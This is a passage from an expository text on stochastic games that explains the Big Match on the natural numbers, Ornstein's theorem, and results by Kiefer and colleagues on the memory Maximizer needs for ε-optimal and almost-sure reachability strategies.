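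The argument breaks down if Minimizer has infinitely many actions, even with finitely many states. Kiefer and colleagues show this by adding one state before the snowball game. Minimizer chooses a rational number q strictly between 1/2 and 1. The token enters the snowball game with probability q, and otherwise Maximizer loses. The snowball game has value 1, so the new state has value 1/2, and her choice gives him a gift of q − 1/2. If he knows q, he can play the snowball game to within q − 1/2 of its value and reach home with probability at least

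q·(1 − (q − 1/2)) = q·(3/2 − q) ≥ 1/2.

If he has no memory, he falls short of 1 in the snowball game by a fixed amount, and she can choose q so close to 1/2 that he gets less than 1/2 overall. Again, a clock does not help, because the token enters the snowball game at the same time for every q.

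## The Big Match on the natural numbers: no memoryless strategy good from every start

In a finitely branching reachability game, Maximizer can come within any ε of the value from a given start without memory, as the third section showed. A stronger claim is that a single memoryless strategy is ε-optimal from every start. Both claims hold in finite turn-based games, where both players have MD strategies that are optimal from every state. In a countably infinite game, each start can have a good memoryless strategy even though no single memoryless strategy is good from every start.

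### Ornstein's theorem for one player

Ornstein proved in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies* (1969) that in an MDP with a reachability objective, the player always has a memoryless strategy that is good from every start. *Transience in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) extends his proof to every prefix-independent objective, showing that if the player has ε-optimal MD strategies from each state, then a single MD strategy is ε-optimal from all states. The paper applies this to the objective of visiting no state infinitely often, and leaves open whether its result for that objective extends to two players.

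Ornstein's method is to fix the player's moves in rounds until they cover all the states, like plaster on a wall. Number the states s(1), s(2), s(3) and so on, and let δ = ε/2^(i+1) in round i. Maximizer takes an MD strategy σ that is within δ² of optimal from s(i). If he fixed all of its moves, he might ruin other states, because σ may do badly there. He therefore fixes them only on the set G of states from which σ is within δ of optimal. This has two effects:

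- From s(i), the token leaves G with probability at most δ. Each time it leaves, σ falls short of the value there by more than δ, but σ can fall short by only δ² on average. The fixed moves therefore bring him within δ + δ² of the value from s(i), whatever he later decides at the other states.
- No state loses more than δ of its value. Maximizer can still play as he likes until the token enters G, and σ is within δ of optimal from there.

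The losses from all the rounds add up to at most ε, so the fixed moves form a uniformly ε-optimal MD strategy.

The bound on leaving G requires a single player. In an MDP, the expected value of the token's position never rises, so nothing can make up for a loss outside G. In a game, Minimizer can raise this value by giving gifts, so a strategy may be nearly optimal from s(i) and still often lead to states where it does badly.

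### The rules of the game

*Positive Stochastic Games and a Theorem of Ornstein* (Nowak and Raghavan, 1991) showed that Ornstein's theorem fails for concurrent games, using the Big Match on the natural numbers as a counterexample. The token starts at a position x, and Maximizer wants it to reach 0. In each round, both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time, with the following results.

| | Minimizer plays 0 | Minimizer plays 1 |
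|---|---|---|
| Maximizer plays 0 | the token moves to x − 1 | the token moves to x + 1 |
| Maximizer plays 1 | he loses | he wins |

As long as Maximizer plays 0, Minimizer decides which way the token moves. Maximizer ends the game by playing 1, and he wins if Minimizer was trying to move the token up.

The name comes from an older game with only one state where play continues. In each round of that game, one player hides one or two pebbles and the other guesses how many. The hider wins a point if the guess is wrong and loses a point if it is right. Once he hides one pebble, both players must repeat their choices forever. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* explains that a strategy for the hider that uses only a clock or only finite memory is worthless in this game, but that the two together are enough. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) shows that the hider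 can do without a clock by using public memory whose number of settings grows like log n over the first n rounds. It is not known whether fewer settings would be enough.

On the natural numbers, the token's position partly replaces memory. If Maximizer knows where the token started, he can tell from its current position how many more 1s than 0s Minimizer has played.

### The value

The value at position x is

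v(x) = (x + 2)/(2x + 2),

which is 3/4 at position 1, 2/3 at position 2 and about 0.505 at position 100. It is always above 1/2 and tends to 1/2 as x grows.

Minimizer can hold Maximizer to this value by playing 1 with probability v(x) at each position x. If he plays 1, he then wins with probability v(x). If he plays 0, the expected value after the move is

(1 − v(x))·v(x − 1) + v(x)·v(x + 1) = v(x).

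At position 1, for example, this is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4. The expected value therefore stays the same whatever he does, and by the argument from the first section he wins with probability at most v(x). Her strategy is memoryless and optimal from every start. Nowak and Raghavan proved that she has such a strategy in every countable reachability game with finite action sets.

Maximizer has just one way to preserve the value at x, which is to play 1 with probability 1/(x + 1)². But if he does this at every position and Minimizer always plays 1, the token climbs forever with probability

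(1 − 1/(x+1)²) × (1 − 1/(x+2)²) × (1 − 1/(x+3)²) × ... = x/(x + 1).

He then wins with probability only 1/(x + 1), which is 1/2 from position 1 and less than 0.01 from position 100. As on the ladder, value-preserving moves alone are not enough.

### A good strategy for each start

To prevent this, Maximizer can set a ceiling N positions above the start. When the token is n positions below the ceiling, he plays 1 with probability 1/(n + 1)². This probability is 1 at the ceiling, so the token never goes higher.

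This strategy secures a probability of at least N/(2N + 2). To see why, let w(n) = n/(2n + 2) be its worth when the token is n positions below the ceiling. If Minimizer plays 0, he survives the round with probability 1 − 1/(n + 1)² and has n + 1 positions of room, and if she plays 1, he either wins or has n − 1. Both calculations give w(n) again:

(1 − 1/(n+1)²)·w(n+1) = 1/(n+1)² + (1 − 1/(n+1)²)·w(n−1) = w(n).

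So the expected worth stays constant while the token is between 0 and the ceiling. If he gets the token down to 0, he gains, because a win is worth more than w(n). The game ends with probability 1, because his probability of playing 1 in this range is always at least some fixed positive number. At the end, the worth is 1 if he has won and 0 if he has lost, so he wins with probability at least w(N).

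Suppose the token starts at 10 and N = 9, so the ceiling is 19. Maximizer plays 1 with probability 1/100 at position 10, 1/81 at 11, and so on up to 1/4 at 18 and 1 at 19. If Minimizer always plays 0, Maximizer wins with probability about 0.95. Minimizer does better by playing 1 until the token reaches 19 and then playing 0. Maximizer then wins before the token reaches 19 with probability exactly N/(2N + 2) = 0.45, and otherwise loses at 19.

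With a large enough N he can come as close to 1/2 as he likes, but from a small x the value is noticeably higher than 1/2. He can approach that value by playing 1 with probability 1/(x + 1)² until the token reaches a distant position M, then setting a ceiling far above M. His moves preserve the value until the token reaches M, where the value is already close to 1/2, so he loses very little by switching.

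That plan requires him to remember whether the token has reached M, but he can also come within ε of the value from a given start without memory. Kiefer and colleagues attribute the general result, for countable concurrent reachability games with finite action sets, to Secchi (1997). His paper proves that a player has a uniformly ε-optimal memoryless strategy if the value exceeds the utility at only finitely many states. For reachability, the utility is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, so the condition is that only finitely many states outside the target have positive value. Any game satisfies this condition if we count every move out of some finite region as a loss, and with a large enough region this lowers the value from a given start only slightly. The Big Match does not satisfy the condition, because every position has value above 1/2.

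Kiefer and colleagues gave another proof in 2024, based on leaks. For a given start, some n-step strategy comes close to the value, and adding a leak of ε/n to each step lowers its probability of success by at most ε. In the leaky game, value-preserving moves are enough for Maximizer, as in the first section. But n depends on the start, so the leak does too. From states where reaching the target takes many more than n steps, most plays may leak away first.

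### Why no memoryless strategy works everywhere

Let Maximizer use any memoryless strategy, and let f(x) be the probability that it plays 1 at position x. Nowak and Raghavan's proof has two cases.

Suppose the numbers f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on have a finite sum. Minimizer then always plays 1. The token moves only upwards, so Maximizer can win only by playing 1 at some position from x onwards. The probability of this is at most

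f(x) + f(x+1) + f(x+2) + ...,

which tends to 0 as x grows, because it is the tail of a finite sum.

Suppose instead that the sum is infinite. Minimizer then always plays 0. The token moves down one position at a time, and Maximizer loses if he plays 1 anywhere on the way. He wins with probability

(1 − f(x)) × (1 − f(x−1)) × ... × (1 − f(1)) ≤ e^(−(f(1) + ... + f(x))),

which also tends to 0 as x grows.

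In both cases, if the token starts far enough from 0, Minimizer can make Maximizer's probability of winning as small as she likes, although the value of the game from such a start is above 1/2. Maximizer therefore has no uniformly ε-optimal memoryless strategy for any ε below 1/2. The table gives his probability of winning for three choices of f.

| Probability of playing 1 at x | Minimizer's reply | From 10 | From 100 | From 1,000 |
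|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(x + 1)² | always 1 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| 1/(x + 1) | always 0 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | always 0 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.00004 |
| Value of the game | | 0.545 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |

Starting from x, Maximizer needs a substantial chance of playing 1 somewhere above x, or Minimizer can safely let the token climb. He also needs the chance of playing 1 below x to be small, or he will probably lose on the way down. He can meet both conditions for a single start. But if the probabilities f of playing 1 add up to a substantial amount above every x, their sum is infinite, so the total below x grows without limit as x increases, and the second condition fails for large x.

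We can also see where Ornstein's proof breaks down. Let Maximizer start at a large x and use a ceiling N positions higher, with N also large. His strategy is nearly optimal from x. If Minimizer always plays 1, the token still reaches the ceiling with probability (N + 2)/(2N + 2), a little over 1/2, and the strategy is worth 0 there. In an MDP, a nearly optimal strategy could not lead so often to such a bad state. It can here because Minimizer's moves raise the expected value from about 1/2 to about 3/4, which offsets Maximizer's loss at the ceiling. If he fixes his moves at the ceiling, his strategy is bad when play starts there, but if he leaves them open, the moves he has fixed lower down no longer guarantee close to 1/2 from x.

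### Taking turns

The counterexample of Nowak and Raghavan left open whether uniformity can also fail when the players take turns. Kiefer and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can, even with finite branching. In their version of the Big Match, Maximizer first announces the probability that he will play 1. Minimizer then chooses 0 or 1, and chance draws Maximizer's action afterward.

Maximizer can announce 1, 1/2, 1/3 or any other number of the form 1/j. To keep the branching finite, he makes this choice on a ladder, and leaving at rung j announces 1/j. After Minimizer has chosen, he loses with probability 1/j if she chose 0 and wins with probability 1/j if she chose 1. Otherwise the token moves down or up as before.

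The announcement does not weaken his position, since a guarantee has to hold even if Minimizer knows his strategy. All the probabilities in the strategy with a ceiling have the form 1/j, so he can still secure N/(2N + 2) from any start. A memoryless strategy may leave the ladder at random, at rung j with probability p(x, j). This amounts to playing 1 with probability

f(x) = p(x, 1) + p(x, 2)/2 + p(x, 3)/3 + ...,

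and the same two replies by Minimizer defeat it from distant starts.

### One bit that marks the ceiling

One bit of memory is enough to give Maximizer a single strategy that is good from every start. In the Big Match, for example, he can divide the positions into blocks, each twice as long as the one before: 1 to 100, 101 to 300, 301 to 700, 701 to 1,500 and so on. He plays as if there were a ceiling at the end of a block, using the probabilities 1/(n + 1)². The ceiling is at the end of the current block if the bit is 1 and at the end of the next block if it is 0. The bit starts at 0.

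If the token starts at 50, the ceiling is 300. When the token climbs to 101, he sets the bit to 1, which keeps the ceiling at 300, and if it falls back to 100, he resets the bit to 0. If the token starts at 400, the ceiling is 1,500. When the token falls to 300, he would need a third memory setting to keep that ceiling, so he leaves the bit at 0, which lowers the ceiling to 700.

Lowering the ceiling costs him little because it is still 400 positions away. His strategy is then worth 400/802, which is only 1/802 below 1/2. The ceiling never rises again, so he pays such a cost at most once per block. Together with the initial shortfall, the costs are at most

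1/402 + 1/802 + 1/1,602 + ... < 0.005,

so he wins with probability at least 0.495 from every start. In the first block the value can be well above 1/2. If he plays 1 there with probability 1/(x + 1)² instead, he comes within 0.01 of the value from every position. Longer blocks bring him as close as he likes.

### The construction for other games

Kiefer and colleagues prove that Maximizer has a uniformly ε-optimal strategy with one bit of public memory in every countable concurrent reachability game with finite action sets. If the game is turn-based and finitely branching, this strategy can be deterministic.

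The doubled game replaces each state of the original game with two copies, an inner one for bit 0 and an outer one for bit 1. A memoryless strategy in the doubled game is a one-bit strategy in the original. Minimizer can see which copy the token is on, so the memory is public. Both copies have the same value as the original state, because the definition of value already allows the players any amount of memory.

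Maximizer fixes his choices in rounds, as in Ornstein's proof. In round i, he deals with the inner copy of s(i) and the inner copies of all states whose outer copies he fixed in the previous round, skipping any he has already fixed. There are finitely many of these starts, so the finite-horizon argument of the third section gives him one memoryless strategy that is good from all of them and needs only a finite region. He fixes its choices at these inner copies. For any other states that the strategy needs and he has not yet fixed, he uses the outer copies and leaves the inner ones free.

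The strategy may do badly from states near the edge of its region, like the one at the ceiling, but this affects only outer copies. From a free inner copy, Maximizer can stay on the inner layer until the token reaches a fixed inner copy, from which the fixed choices secure nearly the full value. Round i therefore lowers the value of every inner copy by at most ε/2^i, so the total loss is at most ε. In the next round he fixes the inner copies of the states he has just used, with a new region that extends further. In the Big Match, each round fixes the choices for bit 0 in one block and for bit 1 in the next.

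The strategy is reliable only if it starts on the inner layer. In the example with blocks, if the token starts at 300 and the bit is 1, Maximizer plays 1 with certainty and loses if Minimizer plays 0. In *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2020) also double the states to handle a bit of memory, and they copy each transition so that the player can change the bit after seeing where chance moved the token. But their strategies work whichever value the bit has at the start.

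Kiefer and colleagues use the one-bit strategy to build a second turn-based counterexample, in which Maximizer does not need ladders. At each position he can announce only one of the two probabilities that the one-bit strategy would use there. With the blocks above, his options at position 250 would be 1/51², for a ceiling at 300, and 1/451², for a ceiling at 700. One bit of memory lets him choose well from every start, but every memoryless strategy, even a randomized one, still fails from distant positions.

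## A certain win that finite memory and a clock cannot achieve

The one-bit strategy of the previous section requires Minimizer to have finitely many choices at each state. If she can repeatedly choose among infinitely many moves, finite memory and a clock may not be enough for Maximizer, even in a game that he can win with probability 1 from every state.

### No bound on the time

Infinite branching for Minimizer removes the time bound that many of the earlier proofs relied on. In an example from the fifth section, she chooses a number i at a state u, and the token then takes i forced steps to the target. Maximizer wins every play, so u has value 1. But for any n, Minimizer can choose i = n, and the token then reaches the target only at step n + 1, counting her move. The n-step value of u is therefore 0 for every n, so Maximizer cannot guarantee any positive probability of winning by a fixed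 time.

The third section showed that the n-step values converge to the true values if Minimizer has finitely many successors at each state. That proof used a single n at which the values of all the successors were close to their limits, and no such n exists here. The n-step values converge to 1 at every successor of u but to 0 at u, so the limits do not solve the Bellman equations. Applying the Bellman equations once more, to the limits, gives the correct value 1 at u. In such games, iteration from zero may have to continue past the finite stages, like the deletions in the sixth section.

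The example therefore rules out the earlier proof that Maximizer has good memoryless strategies, but it does not show that he needs memory, because he makes no choices in it. Secchi proved that he can come within ε of the value without memory when action sets are finite, which left the case of infinite action sets open.

### The theorem

Kiefer and colleagues settled this question in their paper on reachability games, which they first released in 2022 and revised in 2024. They constructed a turn-based reachability game with the following properties:

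- Maximizer has at most two moves at each of his states.
- From every state, he has a strategy that reaches the target with probability 1 whatever Minimizer does.
- Suppose he uses a strategy with only a clock and finite memory, which may be private and may involve randomization. For every ε > 0, Minimizer then has a reply that holds his probability of reaching the target to at most ε.

Minimizer, the player with infinitely many choices, needs only a clock to come within ε of the value in any such game, as the fourth section showed, but Maximizer needs more than a clock.

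The construction starts from the turn-based Big Match of the previous section and adds restarts, delays and nesting. Restarts defeat memoryless strategies, delays defeat strategies with only a clock, and nesting defeats each larger finite memory in turn.

### Restarts

In the turn-based Big Match, Maximizer wants to bring the token down to position 0. If he plays 1, he wins when Minimizer chose 1 and loses when she chose 0. If he plays 0, the token moves up when she chose 1 and down when she chose 0.

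Kiefer and colleagues add a Minimizer state u, from which she can send the token to any position. When Maximizer loses, the token now returns to u and a new round begins. He can end any round by playing 1 with certainty, which either wins the game or sends the token back to u.

To win with probability 1, Maximizer can remember the position x at which the round began and use a ceiling at x + 1. He plays 1 with probability 1/4 at x, 1/9 at x − 1, 1/16 at x − 2 and so on, and with certainty at the ceiling. By the formula N/(2N + 2) with N = 1, he wins each round with probability at least 1/4. Each round ends with probability 1, because the token stays between 0 and the ceiling. He therefore fails in the first n rounds with probability at most (3/4)^n, which tends to 0 as n grows. He can forget x when a round ends, but Minimizer can make x as large as she likes in the next one.

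Now suppose that Maximizer uses a memoryless strategy, and let f(x) again be the probability that he plays 1 at x. The previous section showed that every such strategy does badly from distant positions, and here Minimizer can choose the position. If the numbers f(x) have a finite sum, she sends the token far out and always plays 1, and the token then probably climbs forever without returning to u.

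If the sum is infinite, she always plays 0. He probably loses on the way down, but he then gets another round, so she must make his chances smaller from round to round. She can start the first round where he wins with probability at most ε/2, the second where he wins with probability at most ε/4, and so on, so that over all rounds he wins with probability at most ε. She can do this because she has infinitely many choices at u and can always pick a more distant start.

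### Delays

A clock might still help Maximizer, since it shows how long play has lasted. To counter this, Kiefer and colleagues let Minimizer delay the token. Each time the token is about to enter a position, she chooses a number j and the token waits j steps. Each delay is finite, so Maximizer's winning strategy still works.

Let f(i, t) be the probability that a strategy with only a clock plays 1 at position i if the token arrives there at time t. For a fixed i, these numbers lie between 0 and 1, so some subsequence converges to a number f(i). Minimizer can wait for a time when f(i, t) is within, say, 2^(−i)·ε/2 of f(i). Maximizer then plays almost as he would under the memoryless strategy f. The errors at all the positions have a finite sum, so Minimizer can use the same two replies as before.

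For example, if he plays 1 with probability 1/t when the token arrives at time t, f(i) is 0 at every position. Minimizer starts the token at position 1, always plays 1, and delays the token's arrival at position i until time 100·2^i at the earliest. He then plays 1 there with probability at most 2^(−i)/100, so he wins with probability at most

1/200 + 1/400 + 1/800 + ... = 1/100.

The table compares this strategy with two memoryless ones and with the strategy that uses a ceiling.

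| When Maximizer plays 1 | Minimizer's reply | Probability that he ever wins |
|---|---|---|
| with probability 1/(x + 1)² at position x | start at 99 and always play 1 | 0.01 |
| with probability 0.01 everywhere | start at 529, then 598, then 667 and so on, and always play 0 | below 0.01 |
| with probability 1/t at time t | start at 1, delay as above and always play 1 | at most 0.01 |
| with a ceiling one above the start of the round | any | 1 |

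In the second row, he wins the first round with probability 0.99^529, or about 0.0049. Each new round starts 69 positions further out, so his probability of winning it is slightly less than half that of the previous round.

We call this game, with its restarts and delays, game 1. Maximizer can win it with probability 1 using one bit of memory. He sets the bit to 0 whenever the token is at u and then uses the blocks from the previous section, so he wins each round with probability at least 0.495. Kiefer and colleagues nest copies of the game inside one another to defeat strategies with more memory.

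### Nesting

Game 2 is game 1 with a separate copy of game 1 added at each position. When the token arrives at position i, Minimizer places it on any state of that position's copy. Maximizer has to reach the copy's target before he can announce his probability of playing 1 at position i. If he loses a round inside the copy, he starts again at the copy's own state u. Similarly, game k + 1 has a copy of game k at every position.

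The copies are there to use up Maximizer's memory. Suppose he has a clock and two private memory settings. With a clock alone he is almost certain to fail in a copy of game 1, so he needs both settings there. He would also like to use them to remember where the current ceiling of the outer game is. But he need not reserve separate parts of his memory for the copies and the outer game, and Kiefer and colleagues point out in their slides that this makes the proof technical.

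For each position i, the proof considers the event that Maximizer either never wins the copy there or plays 1 immediately after winning it. Minimizer can bring the probability of this event arbitrarily close to some upper bound, which depends on Maximizer's setting and the time when he enters the copy. The number a(i) is the largest value that the smaller of the bounds for A and B keeps approaching as time goes on. The proof again splits into two cases.

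Suppose first that the numbers a(i) have an infinite sum. Minimizer then sends the token far out and always plays 0 in the outer game, so either part of the event is bad for Maximizer. She delays the token until the lower level is close to a(i). She cannot see Maximizer's memory, so she tosses a coin to guess whether he is in A or B, and plays against that setting. Her guess is right half the time, so the event has probability at least about a(i)/2, and these bounds also have an infinite sum. If the round starts far enough out, Maximizer is therefore almost certain to fail in a copy or to play 1 at the wrong moment before the token reaches 0.

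If the numbers a(i) have a finite sum, Minimizer always plays 1 in the outer game, so Maximizer wins only if he wins a copy and then plays 1. She delays the token until the lower level is no longer much above a(i). If, at such a late time, she could make him play 1 after the copy with probability much more than 2a(i) in both settings at some state s, she could have placed the token on s, guessed his setting and made the probability higher than the lower level allows. So every state of the copy has at least one setting in which he will play 1 after the copy with probability at most about 2a(i), whatever she does. Kiefer and colleagues call this the forbidden setting for that state and time.

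There are two possibilities while he is in the copy:

- At some point he is in the forbidden setting. He then plays 1 at position i with probability at most about 2a(i).
- He is never in the forbidden setting. The current state and the clock determine which setting is forbidden, so they also determine that he is in the other one. He could therefore play the copy in the same way with only a clock, and Minimizer can hold his chance of winning it as low as she likes.

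Because she always plays 1, the token visits each position at most once. She can start so far out that the sum of 2a(i) from there onwards is small. If a(i) is 1/i², for example, starting at 401 makes this sum less than 0.005. She can also keep the sum of his chances of winning copies without the forbidden setting below 0.005, so he wins the outer game with probability at most about 0.01. The full proof also includes a small error term for each position, which she can make negligible in the same way.

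The same argument leads from game k to game k + 1. With k + 1 settings, Minimizer guesses correctly with probability 1/(k + 1). If Maximizer avoids the forbidden setting throughout a copy of game k, he is using only k settings, so by induction he has almost no chance of winning the copy. The induction requires Minimizer's strategy in a copy to succeed for any starting time and any starting setting, because she does not know his setting when the copy begins. The argument fails for infinite memory because she cannot guess each of infinitely many settings with the same positive probability.

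### Choosing the depth

Maximizer can still win every game k with probability 1. He uses a ceiling at each level and remembers where the current round at that level began. When the token enters a copy, he pauses his outer strategy and plays the winning strategy for the copy. He reaches the copy's target with probability 1 and then resumes the outer strategy.

Maximizer can also use blocks at every level instead of ceilings, which requires only one bit per level. Finite memory is therefore enough for any single game k, although k memory settings are worthless there. In the final game, Minimizer chooses k with her first move. A finite-memory strategy has a number of settings fixed in advance, so she can choose the game whose k equals that number. With unlimited memory, Maximizer can wait for her choice and then use as many bits as he needs.

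Maximizer never has more than two moves to choose from at a time in any of these games, because his only choice is whether to climb a ladder or leave it.

### Ten hopes at once

Kiefer and colleagues present their theorem as the answer to ten hopes. The first is that Maximizer has ε-optimal MD strategies in every turn-based reachability game. The other nine weaken this by giving him extra help or adding an assumption about the game. Each was plausible because that help or assumption makes a difference elsewhere.

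| Extra help or assumption | Where it makes a difference |
|---|---|
| Maximizer may randomize | Concurrent games with finite action sets, where he can then come within ε without memory |
| He has an optimal strategy | Büchi objectives in MDPs, where he then has an optimal MD strategy |
| He can win with probability 1 | Finitely branching reachability games, where he can then do so with an MD strategy |
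| He has no value-lowering moves | Finitely branching reachability games, where he then has an optimal MD strategy |
| Minimizer has no value-raising moves | Finitely branching reachability games, where the winner at each threshold then has an MD strategy |
| The graph has no cycles | Safety in MDPs with infinitely many choices, where MD strategies then come within ε |
| He has a clock | The return loop with a Büchi objective, where a clock is enough to come within ε |
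| He has finite memory | Büchi objectives in acyclic MDPs, where one bit is then enough to come within ε |
| His finite memory is private | The snowball game, where Minimizer can keep him below 1 with a secret coin toss but not with finite public memory |

The theorem refutes all ten hopes at once. Every state of the game has value 1, so no move by either player changes the value, and Maximizer's winning strategies are optimal. The graph has cycles, but we can remove them by encoding the clock in the states. Removing them does not help Maximizer, since a clock was already no use to him in the original game.

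The result also holds for concurrent games and for every objective that generalizes reachability, such as Büchi and parity. *Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) cites this game to explain why its theorem about a clock and one bit requires Minimizer to have finite action sets.

### When one bit is still enough

Only Minimizer's infinite branching causes the problem, because we can replace the other kinds with finite branching, as in the fifth section. The problem also requires infinitely many states. Kiefer and colleagues note in a remark in their paper on memoryless strategies that with finitely many states, Maximizer can come within ε of the value without memory, even against infinite action sets.

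In the game above, Minimizer can also choose among infinitely many options infinitely often in one play. A single such choice is enough to defeat memoryless strategies. Suppose she chooses the starting position of the turn-based Big Match once, with no restarts. The value is 1/2, but against any memoryless strategy she can choose a start from which Maximizer has almost no chance of winning. With the bit and the blocks, he can again get close to 1/2 wherever she starts.

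Kiefer and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, a single strategy using one public bit of memory is ε-optimal from every state if every play contains only finitely many visits to states where Minimizer has infinitely many actions. If the players take turns, this strategy can be deterministic.

The number of infinite choices may have no fixed limit. For example, Minimizer might first choose a number k and then get k more infinite choices. Kiefer and colleagues therefore give each state an ordinal rank that bounds how many such choices can still come. The rank never rises during play and falls after every infinite choice.

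For each rank, the proof treats all states of lower rank as targets, each with a payoff equal to its value in the original game. A random move can turn these payoffs into ordinary reachability. For a payoff of 0.7, it sends the token to the real target with probability 0.7 and to a losing state otherwise. The one-bit theorem then gives Maximizer a strategy for each rank.

He follows the strategy for the current rank and resets the bit to 0 whenever the rank falls. He needs no extra memory for the rank, because the current state determines it. Only countably many ranks occur, so he can allow an error of ε/2 for one, ε/4 for another, and so on, which keeps the total error at most ε.

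This method does not apply to the nested games because, from every state except the target, play can return to a state u or to another delay as often as Minimizer likes. No ordinal can bound the number of infinite choices still to come, since the ordinal would have to decrease infinitely often, which is impossible.

### Two questions from 2017

The theorem also answers a question that Kiefer and colleagues left open in their paper on strong determinacy. The question was whether Maximizer has an MD strategy that wins with probability 1 whenever he can win with probability 1, in reachability games with infinite branching and in co-Büchi games with finite branching. Minimizer was already known to need infinite memory in some games of both kinds, but this did not settle what Maximizer needs to win with probability 1.

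In the nested games, which have a reachability objective and infinite branching, Maximizer can win with probability 1, but a memoryless deterministic (MD) strategy gives him almost no chance of winning.

The 2017 paper also states that a positive answer for co-Büchi games would imply one for reachability games. The answer for reachability games is no, so the two papers together imply that the answer for co-Büchi games is also no.

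A remark in the later paper leads to the same conclusion more directly. Kiefer and colleagues turn the nested games into finitely branching co-Büchi games by giving Minimizer a ladder for each infinite choice. Maximizer must visit bad states only finitely often, and every state is bad except the target and the rungs of Minimizer's ladders. As in the Büchi game of the fifth section, Minimizer loses if she stays on a ladder forever, so she has to choose a number. If she always leaves and the token never reaches the target, it visits bad states infinitely often and Maximizer loses. Maximizer therefore wins in the same cases as before.

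Choosing a larger number on a ladder takes longer, so a clock could help Maximizer find out how far away Minimizer has started a round. Her delays prevent this, and almost the same proof as before shows that a clock and finite private memory are still useless to him.

Finitely branching co-Büchi games therefore differ both from Büchi games, where MD strategies are enough for a certain win, and from co-Büchi MDPs, where they are enough to come within ε of the value.

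The same game answers a question Secchi raised in 1998 about games with rewards. Suppose every bad state pays 1, every other state pays −1, and a player wants to minimize the expected limit superior of the rewards. The limit superior is 1 if the token visits bad states infinitely often and −1 otherwise, so the player has the same task as Maximizer in the co-Büchi game. The player therefore needs infinite memory even to come within ε of the best possible result.
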